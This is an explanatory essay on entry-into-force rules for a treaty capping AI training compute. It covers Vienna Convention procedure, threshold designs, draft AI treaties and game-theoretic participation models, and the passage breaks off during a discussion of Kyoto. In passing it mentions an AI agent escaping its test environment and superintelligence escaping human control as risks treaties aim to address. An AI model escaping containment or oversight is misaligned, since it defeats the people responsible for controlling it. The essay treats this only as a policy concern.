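# Designing entry-into-force rules for an international AI agreement

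## What does an entry-into-force rule do, and why does it matter for AI?

An entry-into-force rule is the treaty clause that sets when the treaty becomes binding law. After agreeing on a text, governments usually sign it, obtain whatever approval national law requires, and only then formally consent to be bound. The clause sets what consent is needed before the obligations begin. It appears among the "final clauses", the procedural articles on matters such as signature, amendment and withdrawal. For an agreement on advanced AI, meaning one that limits the training of the most capable models or lets inspectors check on it, the clause affects whether the agreement binds anyone, which states it binds, and how soon.

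### From adoption to entry into force

Suppose forty states negotiate a treaty whose main obligation is a compute cap, a fixed limit on the computation used in any AI training run on a party's territory. The cap is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Three of the states, the fictional Arden, Belmar and Corvia, have large AI industries. Arden and Belmar are cautious and want the cap, but Corvia, their rival, has doubts. The treaty's entry condition, meaning what the text requires before the treaty enters into force, is twenty ratifications followed by a ninety-day wait.

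The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs treaties between states, sets out the general rules for what happens next. The first step is adoption, the formal act that settles the text. Under Article 9, an international conference adopts a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The conference adopts the text on 1 March 2027, although Corvia votes against it. No state has a duty to respect the cap yet.

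Under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's provisions on how states give their consent, on the manner or date of entry into force, on reservations and on the work of the depositary apply from the adoption of the text. The entry-into-force clause could not start the treaty if it had no legal effect until the treaty had started. But the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* explains that states cannot use a treaty's own amendment procedure before the treaty is in force, so negotiators who later regret the number twenty must conclude a further agreement to change it.

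The treaty then opens for signature on 1 April, which allows the four weeks or so that the UN Secretariat asks for to prepare the originals. Arden and Belmar sign; Corvia does not. In most multilateral treaties, a signature only endorses the treaty, and consent to be bound comes later. A signatory takes on no positive duties, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States and Israel sent notifications of that kind about the statute of the International Criminal Court. Whether one oversized training run would "defeat" a compute cap is arguable, and Article 18 does not list forbidden acts.

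Each state then decides whether to ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound. "Ratification" can refer to domestic approval or to the international act of consent, but only the international act counts towards entry into force. Arden's parliament approves the treaty in the autumn of 2027, but Arden's consent takes effect internationally only when its government deposits an instrument of ratification, signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, with the depositary. The depositary is the treaty's custodian, very often the UN Secretary-General, and determines when the entry condition has been met. "Acceptance" and "approval" are other names for the same consent, and a state that never signed can join by accession. All of these count towards the twenty needed.

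The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that the gap between signature and ratification allows states time to seek approval at home and pass the laws that give the treaty domestic effect. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so Belmar's bill can sit in committee for years without putting Belmar in breach.

After its deposit, Arden is what the Vienna Convention calls a "contracting State". It has consented to the treaty but has no duty to enforce the cap until the treaty enters into force. Until then, Article 18 requires only that it avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and even that duty applies only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed". A state that ratifies early and then waits a long time for others therefore has some legal ground for no longer honoring that duty.

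The twentieth instrument arrives on 10 January 2029 and starts the waiting period. In existing treaties this period ranges from thirty days to twelve months, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003). It gives states time to pass legislation or bring it into effect, and it gives the depositary time to notify them of the date the treaty will enter into force. That happens on the ninetieth day, 10 April 2029, when Arden and nineteen other states become parties and must perform the treaty in good faith. Belmar deposits its instrument on 1 June, and under the usual clause for latecomers, with the same ninety-day wait, the cap binds it from 30 August. Corvia does not join, and under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent.

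Under Article 28, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party has no obligation in relation to acts that took place before the treaty entered into force for it. A training run that Belmar's firms finish on 29 August therefore does not breach the treaty. The entry condition also stops protecting the parties once the treaty is in force. If withdrawals reduce the number of parties below twenty, the treaty remains in force for the rest unless its text provides for an end. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lapses if withdrawals leave it with fewer than sixteen parties, but most treaties have no such provision.

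### Types of entry condition

A treaty that contains no entry condition at all falls under the default rule of Article 24(2): it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented. That would give each of the forty states a veto. The United Nations handbook on final clauses records that this rule has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Drafters write their own condition instead, and for the imaginary cap it might take any of these forms:

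- A count of states: "This Treaty shall enter into force on the ninetieth day after the deposit of the twentieth instrument of ratification."
- A weighted threshold: "This Treaty shall enter into force on the ninetieth day after States holding at least 80 per cent of the computing power recorded in Annex A have deposited their instruments of ratification."
- Required parties: "This Treaty shall enter into force 180 days after all States listed in Annex B have deposited their instruments of ratification."
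- A calendar date: "This Treaty shall enter into force on 1 January 2029 for the States that have ratified it by that date."
- A combination: "This Treaty shall enter into force on 1 January 2029, provided that fifteen States, including at least two of those listed in Annex B, have ratified it; failing that, on the ninetieth day after they have done so."

The most common form is a count of ratifications, and the number required varies widely. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two states, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control needed forty, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. A large number is meant to secure broad acceptance before any state takes on duties. But a count does not specify which states must join, so twenty ratifications from states without a single large data centre would satisfy the first clause above. Drafters must also decide how to count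 a body such as the European Union, which can join some treaties alongside its member states. The standard clause does not count the organisation's own instrument in addition to those of its members.

A weighted threshold counts ratifying states by their share of something that matters to the treaty. For instance, the founding terms of the International Copper Study Group (1989) required states accounting for at least 80 per cent of trade in copper, and set out the shares in an annex so that the depositary only had to add them up. At a threshold of 80 per cent, any state with more than 20 per cent has a blocking share, even if the treaty does not name it as a required party, because all the others together cannot reach the threshold without it.

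A treaty can explicitly require particular states to ratify before it enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists forty-four states, all of which must ratify, and it has never entered into force. A treaty can also identify a required state by description. The statutes of a genetic engineering centre set up in 1983 required twenty-four ratifications, including the host state's, and an AI treaty could likewise require ratification by the state that is to host its inspectorate.

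Treaties rarely set a calendar date without conditions, because nobody can be sure of collecting the ratifications in time. A 1949 agreement on customs rules for road traffic did so, setting 1 January 1950. More often the date is conditional. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, for example, was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven ratifications had arrived from parties representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption.

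Some treaties combine conditions in more unusual ways, which may be more instructive for AI. A 1991 European agreement on combined transport, the carriage of goods by more than one means of transport, required eight states to join and one or more lines of the network to run continuously through at least four of them. The drafters based this condition on what the treaty needed in order to function. The constitution of the UN Industrial Development Organization required eighty states to ratify and then, after consulting one another, notify the depositary that they agreed to let it take effect. This made entry into force depend on a deliberate final decision, whereas the other forms depend only on numerical thresholds or a date.

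### Two ways for the rule to go wrong

If an entry condition is too loose, the result can be premature entry, where a treaty takes effect without a state it needs. In the story above, Arden and Belmar end up under a cap while Corvia's firms train whatever they like. This may be worse for Arden and Belmar than no treaty, and possibly worse for everyone if the least careful developer takes the lead. If the condition is too tight, the result can be blocked entry, where states that would gain from an agreement among themselves, and have consented to it, are left with a text that has no legal force. The United Nations handbook on final clauses describes the same trade-off. It says that requiring particular categories of state brings those crucial to a treaty into it from the outset, but normally delays entry into force.

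A hypothetical example shows how the two errors are connected. Suppose that only Arden, Belmar and Corvia matter, and that they have independent chances of 90, 80 and 50 per cent of ratifying within three years. All three ratify in 36 per cent of cases and none does in 1 per cent. In the remaining 63 per cent, only some ratify, and the rule determines whether the agreement takes effect.

| Entry condition | In force with a capable state outside | Some have ratified, but not in force | In force with all three |
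|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 63% | 0% | 36% |
| Any two | 49% | 14% | 36% |
| All three | 0% | 63% | 36% |

Tightening the condition moves cases from the first column to the second and leaves the third unchanged. On these assumptions, the rule only determines what happens to a treaty that some states have ratified and others have not, and it does nothing to bring Corvia in.

Not every case in the first two columns is a mistake, though. If Arden and Belmar would be safer under a cap that binds only the two of them, a treaty in force without Corvia is a success, and the failures are in the second column. If a cap without Corvia is dangerous, blocking entry into force is the correct result. The right condition therefore depends on what the treaty obliges states to do, and a single treaty may contain both duties that work among a few states and duties that do not.

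The assumption that the chances stay fixed is the weakest part of the example, because states consider the entry condition when deciding whether to ratify. Arden may hesitate under a loose rule because it could be bound while Corvia is free, but ratify at once under a strict rule that removes this risk. If the strict rule made Arden and Belmar certain to ratify, the chance of all three joining would rise from 36 to 50 per cent, which is Corvia's own chance. But a strict rule can also make ratification less likely. If Corvia knows the treaty cannot start without it, it can hold out for concessions, or stay away and leave the others without a treaty, so its 50 per cent may fall. Which effect is larger will differ from treaty to treaty and cannot be determined from the table.

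### Why AI sharpens the problem

Advanced AI makes both errors more serious. Only a few states, above all the United States and China, have the chips, data centres and engineers to train the most capable models. A treaty could therefore collect many ratifications without any from the states that matter, while a rule that requires those states to ratify gives each of them a veto. The technology also changes within months. A treaty that spends three years collecting ratifications, and up to another year in its waiting period, may enter into force with a FLOP limit set for an earlier generation of models or an outdated annex of computing shares. Delay is therefore a form of blocked entry, even when every state eventually ratifies. Private firms also do most of the development, and a treaty does not ordinarily bind them directly. Each state must first pass or enforce its own law, which is one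 of the main reasons governments need time before ratifying. Until that law is in place, a firm can keep training at home, and afterwards it may still be able to move a training run to a state that never joined.

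## What do existing AI conventions and draft AI treaties say about taking effect?

The first binding international treaty devoted to AI is a Council of Europe convention on human rights, and its condition for entry into force is easy to meet. Researchers and campaigners wrote the draft treaties that would limit the training of powerful models, and these drafts have no official standing. They cover thresholds and inspections in far more detail than how the treaty would take effect. One draft could enter into force once any two states ratify it. Another sets deadlines that run from entry into force but has no rule for when that happens.

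### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of forty-six states, separate from the European Union (EU), opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature on 5 September 2024. Under Article 30, five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must consent to be bound. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends, so a fifth ratification on 10 January would bring it into force on 1 May. Because Article 30 refers to "signatories" rather than states, it appears to let the EU's own ratification count towards the five, which the standard clause for organisations like the EU would not allow.

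Ten signatories signed the convention on the day it opened: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Canada, Japan and others signed later. A year after opening, the convention had not entered into force. The official chart of signatures and ratifications, kept by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office, is the only reliable source on the convention's status, because some web pages describe ratified global AI treaties that do not exist.

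The low number suits the convention's scope. Each party must ensure that its public authorities, and private bodies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Parties have some choice about how to address the risks from other private firms' use of AI. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use. These exclusions cover much of what a compute cap would have to regulate.

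Norway can protect its residents from a biased welfare algorithm whether or not China does the same, and it loses no strategic advantage by going first. Entering into force too early therefore poses little risk for a treaty of this kind. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino could bring the convention into force by themselves, and each would get most of its benefits. If the same five states ratified a compute cap, they would probably not stop any large training runs.

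### A compute cap that any two states could start

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty in fourteen articles. Its main rule requires parties to prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Under Article XIII, the treaty enters into force 60 days after any two states have ratified it. For states that join later, it takes effect 30 days after they deposit their instruments.

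Miotti took some principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and a 2023 blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, but he did not adopt the two older treaties' much stricter conditions for entry into force. The nuclear treaty required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states. The chemical weapons treaty required sixty-five ratifications and could not take effect until two years after it opened for signature.

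The clause would let two small states with no AI developers or large data centres bring the treaty into force. Suppose Delmere and Estoria are two such states, and Estoria deposits the second instrument on 1 June 2027. The treaty would enter into force on 31 July. The cap would not stop any training runs, since neither state could host one. But Article II also requires parties to prohibit the deployment, possession and use of systems above the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimated that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Hospitals and ministries in both states would have to give up most of the leading AI services, while the firms that make them would lose two small markets.

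The treaty's institutions would fare no better with Delmere and Estoria as the only parties. Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith for an international agency that would verify compliance and adjust the thresholds, but the two would be negotiating only with each other. Under Article V, they are to report large concentrations of AI hardware to "relevant international authorities", but no article creates these authorities. A year after entry into force, a conference in Geneva would review the threshold with only two delegations present.

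The early start would also affect other states, because they can sign only until the treaty enters into force and must then accede to the text as it stands. The draft has no amendment article, so if Arden, one of the large AI states in the earlier example, later wanted a different rule on existing models, it would have to persuade the parties to conclude a further agreement or start a new treaty. A new treaty might be easier, so the damage would be limited. It would be more harmful if the treaty entered into force too early with Arden and Belmar bound and Corvia free.

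Under this clause, no holdout can keep the treaty from taking effect. If the first two ratifications came from the United States and China, the treaty would bind the two leading AI powers within 60 days, without waiting for states that have little to regulate. Some of its duties, such as the emergency hotline and the protection of whistleblowers, would also have some value between almost any two states. But the clause lets any two states bring the treaty into force, and the cap is useful only with certain pairs.

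### Deadlines without a starting date

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires supervision of those above 10^22. It also requires states to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips into declared, monitored facilities.

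None of the draft's fifteen articles sets an entry condition. There is nothing on signature, ratification, accession or a depositary, and nothing on provisional application, which means applying a treaty by agreement before it enters into force. The final article deals only with duration and withdrawal. Yet three provisions depend on the missing date:

- Under Article V, each party has 120 days from entry into force to locate, register and consolidate its chip clusters.
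- Under Article XIV, the first review conference meets three years after entry into force.
- Under Article II, any further training of a model created before entry into force counts as "post-training", which has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

Under the third provision, a long and public wait for ratifications would give developers a reason to complete their largest training runs before the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues intend existing AI services to keep running under supervision, so a model trained before that date can stay in use however large it is. A firm that finished a run of 10^26 FLOP the day before entry into force could keep the model, although it could modify it only modestly afterwards. If the firm finished the same run a day later, it would break the agreement. The draft contains no rule for the period before entry into force.

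If governments adopted the draft as written, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply, and the treaty would take effect only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. That would work well if only the United States and China had negotiated the text, since neither would be bound before the other, but it would not work well if forty states had negotiated it.

The draft's institutions make the United States and China indispensable, even though no clause requires them to ratify. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, the governing body, which appoints the head of the technical body, adopts the budget and must agree unanimously to short-notice inspections of suspected sites. A supervised training run (between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP) can begin only after inspectors from both countries have approved it in writing at the facility. If the agreement started without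 China, no such run could lawfully begin in any party that followed the text, except for activities the technical body had exempted, while China's developers would face no limit.

Scher and colleagues recognize this problem in their notes, where they write that any viable agreement needs both countries as parties and estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months. They also present the text as an illustration that negotiators would have to complete. The omission is therefore understandable, but it makes the draft look easier to bring into force safely than it is.

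The draft would be difficult to implement on its first day. Under Article VI, chip production must stop at any plant where monitoring is not in place, and it can continue only when the technical body declares the monitoring acceptable. Article V requires the same body to approve any planned transfer of AI chips. If that body has no staff when the agreement starts, the parties would have to halt production and shipments of AI chips until it does. Under an appendix, states would register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day and clusters of 1,000 by the tenth. Governments would have to pass laws and collect data beforehand, but the draft includes no waiting period for this work.

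A state leaving Miotti's treaty must give six months' notice and explain its reasons. Under the MIRI draft, it must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, either hand its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment over to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Arden could not safely ratify the MIRI draft in the hope that Corvia would follow, because Arden would lose its AI industry if it left. A state facing those terms would probably want a guarantee that its rivals were bound on the same day, which only a strict entry condition can give.

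### The earlier MIRI version

An earlier form of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same 120-day deadlines and three-year review, and it also lacks an entry condition. Its institutions are quite different, however, and so is the number of states it would need to function. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law.

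In this version the Executive Council has fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France) hold five of the seats, and the parties elect states to the other ten. Most decisions need a simple majority, with two-thirds of the council present. If that quorum is counted against all fifteen seats, the ten elected members together could form one without any of the permanent five, so the treaty could operate without the United States and China, at least on paper. With only two parties, which Miotti's clause allows, the council could never reach a quorum.

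The two MIRI versions would also have opposite effects on training runs in the first weeks. Under the web version, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the new agency has not responded within 30 days, although the agency can give notice that it needs longer. If the agency had no staff, every such run would go ahead. The later version requires written approval, so all of these runs would be blocked if there were no inspectors. The choice between these defaults matters most just after entry into force, when the institutions are weakest.

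### The texts side by side

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which developers above a compute threshold would face audits and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. "Conditional" refers to when development must pause, not when the treaty takes effect. The proposal is not in the table because it is a set of recommendations rather than an article-by-article text.

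| Text | Entry condition | Required parties | Arrangements before entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Five signatories, including three member states, then a wait of at least three months | None by name | None |
| Miotti | Two ratifications, then 60 days | None | None; the parties negotiate an agency afterwards |
| Scher and colleagues | None | None in law; the United States and China in practice | None in the articles; appendices suggest early data-sharing and a staged path |
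| If Anyone Builds It | None | None; five council seats for the Security Council's permanent members | None |

No draft ties entry into force to computing power, chip production or named states, so negotiators would have to decide from scratch whether and how to do so. They would also have to decide what to do about Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and accept inspections without becoming a party, as it does with nuclear safeguards. An entry condition that counts ratifications by states would not cover such a declaration, so the drafters would need a separate clause if they wanted the treaty to wait for it.

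The compute caps in the drafts could go out of date while states are ratifying, and under both drafts the power to update them begins only once the treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when an agreement starts more capable than one trained with the same compute today. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the limit immediately where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Under Miotti's draft, the first scheduled review comes a year after entry into force.

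## Which AI commitments need nearly every capable state, and which work with a few?

An entry condition should be stricter the more a state outside the treaty can undo, and the faster it can do so. A state that refuses to report its AI accidents does little harm to those that do report them, but a state that keeps training larger models can cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Few states can train leading models, so even a commitment that needs nearly all of those states may need only a handful of ratifications.

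### What a non-party can undo

Incident notification, a promise to warn the other parties about serious accidents such as an AI agent escaping its test environment or the theft of a model, can work with only two states. If Arden and Belmar exchange warnings, each can check its own laboratories for the same fault, whatever Corvia does. Accidents in Corvia go unreported, as they did before the treaty. The main risk is that a report of a weakness leaks to a rival who can exploit it.

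Shared testing, in which governments examine each other's models or pool their methods, also works with a few states if their firms build leading models. Scholefield and colleagues list AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so a small group could start with existing staff. They also describe the science of testing as immature. Small changes to a prompt can shift a result significantly, and the British institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. States therefore gain from better methods whether or not a rival takes part. A non-party can still release an untested model, and if anyone can download it, people in Arden can run it the same day. Arden then faces a new danger, but it keeps what it has learned about its own models.

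Safety standards, such as compulsory audits or protection against theft, are harder to classify because the burden they place on developers varies. If the burden is light, a few large markets can spread the standard, since a firm that wants to sell in Arden and Belmar must meet their rules wherever it is based. If it is heavy, developers can move their work to Corvia, perhaps within months if they can rent data centres there. A standard that delays every new model by half a year has much the same effect as a cap on training, and it needs the same participation.

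Chip tracking depends on a few particular states. Scher and colleagues think it is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. A non-party that only buys chips can smuggle some, though probably slowly and in limited numbers, while one that makes them can sell untracked chips from its next shipment onwards. A non-party with no chip industry would need years to build one, but the chips it already owns stay outside the system.

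A cap or halt on training needs the widest participation among capable states, because a single determined non-party can defeat it.

### How long a lead lasts

Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain about six months, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

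These figures point to different clauses. If a cap started with the United States but without China, China would have about six months to join before the American lead disappeared, and a ninety-day wait for latecomers would use up half of that time. If the cap started with both, the parties would have a year or two to bring in everyone else, so there would be little reason to delay the treaty for a long list of ratifications. They would have to act within that period, though, and the first review conference in the MIRI draft, three years after entry into force, would probably come too late to deal with a third developer.

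These estimates are rough because they rest on 2025 data from Artificial Analysis, a company that scores AI models, and one strong release could change the gap considerably. They also measure the gap while the leader is still advancing. Followers learn from leaders' products, so they may slow down once the leader stops, although engineers and investors might also move to wherever training continues. Catching up with the leader would not necessarily mean reaching a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. They expect that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely it is that hardware will spread and feedback loops in AI research will speed up, which would make a lead less useful. Negotiators would need a new measurement before relying on a six-month margin.

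### When staying out always pays

Economists have studied participation mainly in environmental treaties, where they call a required number of ratifications a minimum participation rule. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) treated problems such as ozone loss and overfishing as prisoners' dilemmas, in which each state does better by staying out whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all joined.

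Suppose a treaty would have Arden, Belmar and Corvia slow down their AI firms. Each state that does so gives each of the three states 4 points of added safety, but itself loses 6 points of commercial and military advantage. The table shows one state's total points.

| This state's choice | Neither of the others joins | One other joins | Both others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Stay out | 0 | 4 | 8 |

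In every column, a state gets 2 points more by staying out than by joining. If the treaty binds each state as soon as it ratifies, none ratifies and each gets 0, although each would get 6 if all three joined.

If the treaty instead enters into force only once all three states ratify, each has a reason to do so. If Corvia refuses, the treaty does not start, the others do not slow down, and Corvia gets 0 instead of 8. If it ratifies, it gets 6 when the others ratify too and loses nothing when they do not.

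If the treaty needed only two members to enter into force, Arden and Belmar could bring it into force. Each would get 2, and neither would want to drop out beforehand, because the treaty would then fail and it would get 0. Corvia would stay out and get 8. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, found a similar result in a model where states first choose the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and then decide how much to do. Only some states join, and the minimum keeps them from leaving. This helps explain why states that do not intend to sign often accept such a rule.

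The main objection to relying on minimum participation is that states bargain over the threshold, and those that expect to stay out will want a low one. In the example, a threshold of three produces 18 points in total and a threshold of two only 12, but Corvia prefers two if it expects to be the state left outside.

States can also agree on a high entry-into-force threshold and weaken the obligations instead. Barrett notes that a treaty with full participation can still suffer from free riding, because every party may promise too little. A compute cap would be easy to weaken. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals that start regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and negotiators could attract every capable state by setting the limit above any training run those states had planned. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a statistical study of treaty ratification, is more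 encouraging. It found that specific obligations reduced participation by a small, statistically insignificant amount, and that provisions for assistance increased it substantially. But before a treaty opens for signature, negotiators may remove terms that would keep states away, and ratification data would not show those terms.

The three-state rule has another weakness. If Corvia refuses to ratify, Arden and Belmar can sign a new treaty between themselves and get 2 each instead of 0. If Corvia expects this, it has little reason to ratify the original. The strict rule works in a prisoners' dilemma only if the others would really abandon the project. Barrett finds the same difficulty with punishments, since threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would also hurt the states that made them.

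The number of states also matters, but theory gives no single answer. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), writing on climate treaties in *Creating a good atmosphere*, found that the best ratification level was fairly robust to changes in circumstances and that having many countries could improve a treaty's prospects. A training cap depends on too few states to benefit much from large numbers. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, showed that only a "small" number of states can sustain full cooperation, but depending on the problem, "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as two hundred. His 2000 article adds that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation between two states even when they are free to renegotiate, but may fail among three or more. That is an argument for building a cap around an American-Chinese agreement, at least until a third state can train comparable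 models.

### When states join if others do

In an assurance game, each state prefers to join if enough others do. Suppose any one of the three could lose control of a powerful system and harm them all. A cap then protects nobody unless all three respect it. A state that stays out gains some advantage over rivals that hold back, but it still risks disaster.

| This state's choice | Neither of the others joins | One other joins | Both others join |
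|---|---|---|---|
| Join | −4 | −2 | 6 |
| Stay out | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If both other states join, Corvia does better by joining (6 points) than by staying out (4 points). But it would lose 4 points by joining alone, so the three can also remain stuck with nobody joining. Suppose Corvia thinks the other two will either both join or both stay out. Without an entry condition, it should join only if it thinks the chance of both joining is above two-thirds. If the agreement takes effect only when all three ratify, Corvia cannot end up restrained while a rival is free, so ratifying makes sense even if that chance is small. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes minimum participation rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

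The strict condition is also more believable in this game. Arden and Belmar would get −2 each from a treaty without Corvia, so they have no reason to make one, and Corvia cannot count on them to go ahead without it. Letting the treaty take effect with two members would be riskier. Corvia would probably join after Arden and Belmar, but they would be exposed until it did.

No entry condition helps if Corvia would rather race than pause even when everyone else would pause too. The drafters would have to change what Corvia gains from joining. The Montreal Protocol did this by threatening trade restrictions against non-parties. Barrett argues that such sanctions can make joining resemble a coordination game, in which states want to do what the others do, even though the underlying problem is still a prisoners' dilemma. An AI treaty could reserve chips and AI services for its parties. The threat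 would be fairly credible, because withholding chips from a non-party also slows a rival, but it would have much less effect on a state that makes its own chips.

### Which game fits AI?

RAND, an American research organisation, has leaned towards the prisoners' dilemma as a model. Its *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the game to the United States and China. According to RAND's summary, each country could race for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge, or both could conclude that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single round of the game, in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

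Others think the danger of losing control changes states' incentives to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) names three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and superintelligence escaping human control, which could be far worse than the other two. It also says that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of such a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reports a similar argument from Katzke, Futerman and Young, who call the race a "trust dilemma" in which mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. The paper's own model has two states that each choose to race or pause, and the state in front may be able to pause from a position of strength while the one behind is tempted to cut corners. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats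 capability races as prisoners' dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game (also called a stag hunt), and standard-setting as a coordination problem.

The disagreement depends on whether a state would rather race while its rival pauses or have both pause. Suppose Arden values a shared pause at 0, winning the race at 10 and losing control at −100, and is sure to win if Belmar pauses. If Arden puts the chance of losing control at 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 4.5, so it is tempted to race. At 15 per cent, racing alone is worth −6.5, so it prefers the shared pause. Its preference switches at about 9 per cent. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, but the clause has to work for what governments believe, and their estimates may differ.

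Shared fear may also be a less reliable basis for cooperation than it seems. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, discussed an experiment in which six players received €40 each and had to contribute €120 between them over ten rounds. If they fell short, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever was left. Half of the ten groups failed, probably because the players could not communicate. Barrett calculated that a treaty would solve the problem. If everyone joins, each player pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five do best by cutting their total to €84, and the leaver must pay the remaining €36 and keeps only €4, so nobody gains by leaving. But when Barrett made the threshold for catastrophe uncertain, coordination normally collapsed and states again faced something like a prisoners' dilemma.

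For AI, this uncertainty is very large. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold's value to prompt collective action. The ten-thousandfold range in proposed FLOP limits partly reflects different aims, but it suggests that estimates for AI are far less precise than that. Governments that fear losing control of AI may still disagree about whether the next training run would be dangerous, and each may decide that it can safely do one more.

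Drafters can choose a clause for a training cap without first settling whether states face an assurance game or a prisoners' dilemma. If the treaty cannot start without every capable state, and the others will not go ahead without Corvia, Corvia is choosing between a shared pause and a shared race, and it prefers the pause in both games. The games differ after entry into force, when Corvia could secretly break the cap. Cheating would lower its payoff from 6 to 4 in the assurance game but raise it from 6 to 8 in the prisoners' dilemma.

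Barrett (2000) argues that a treaty able to deter states from staying out can also deter breaches, since the worst a party can do is behave like a non-party. The argument holds only if the other parties notice the breach and respond in time. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice before withdrawal, about twice the estimated American lead, so a state that discovered cheating might have to rely on its right to suspend the treaty over a serious breach. A government that suspects it is in a prisoners' dilemma therefore needs both its rival's ratification and inspections that work from the day the cap begins.

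## How have treaties that weight ratifications by economic share worked?

If a training cap should not take effect without the states that could defeat it, drafters can name those states or set a weighted threshold that the treaty cannot reach without them. Negotiators of climate, ozone and shipping treaties set weighted thresholds, based on emissions, consumption of chemicals and merchant fleet size. Those treaties took between eleven months and sixteen years to enter into force.

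### The blocking-share rule

If the threshold is a fraction T of the total, a state has a blocking share when it holds more than 1 − T, since the others then hold less than T. To block entry into force, a state needs more than 45 per cent if the threshold is 55 per cent, and more than one-third if it is two-thirds.

The same calculation works for groups of states. If T is the share required for entry into force and states with a combined share of h have already decided to stay out, any other state with a share above 1 − T − h can block the treaty. A state of modest size can therefore gain a veto without any change to the treaty's text.

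### Kyoto and the American withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December 1997, set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. To bring it into force, at least 55 parties to its parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), had to ratify it, including industrialised states that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would take effect ninety days after both thresholds were met.

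In the table of shares that the UNFCCC secretariat compiled for the conference, the United States had 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. No state had more than 45 per cent, so at adoption no single state could block the protocol. The United States later decided not to ratify, and Australia, with 2.1 per cent, stayed out until December 2007.

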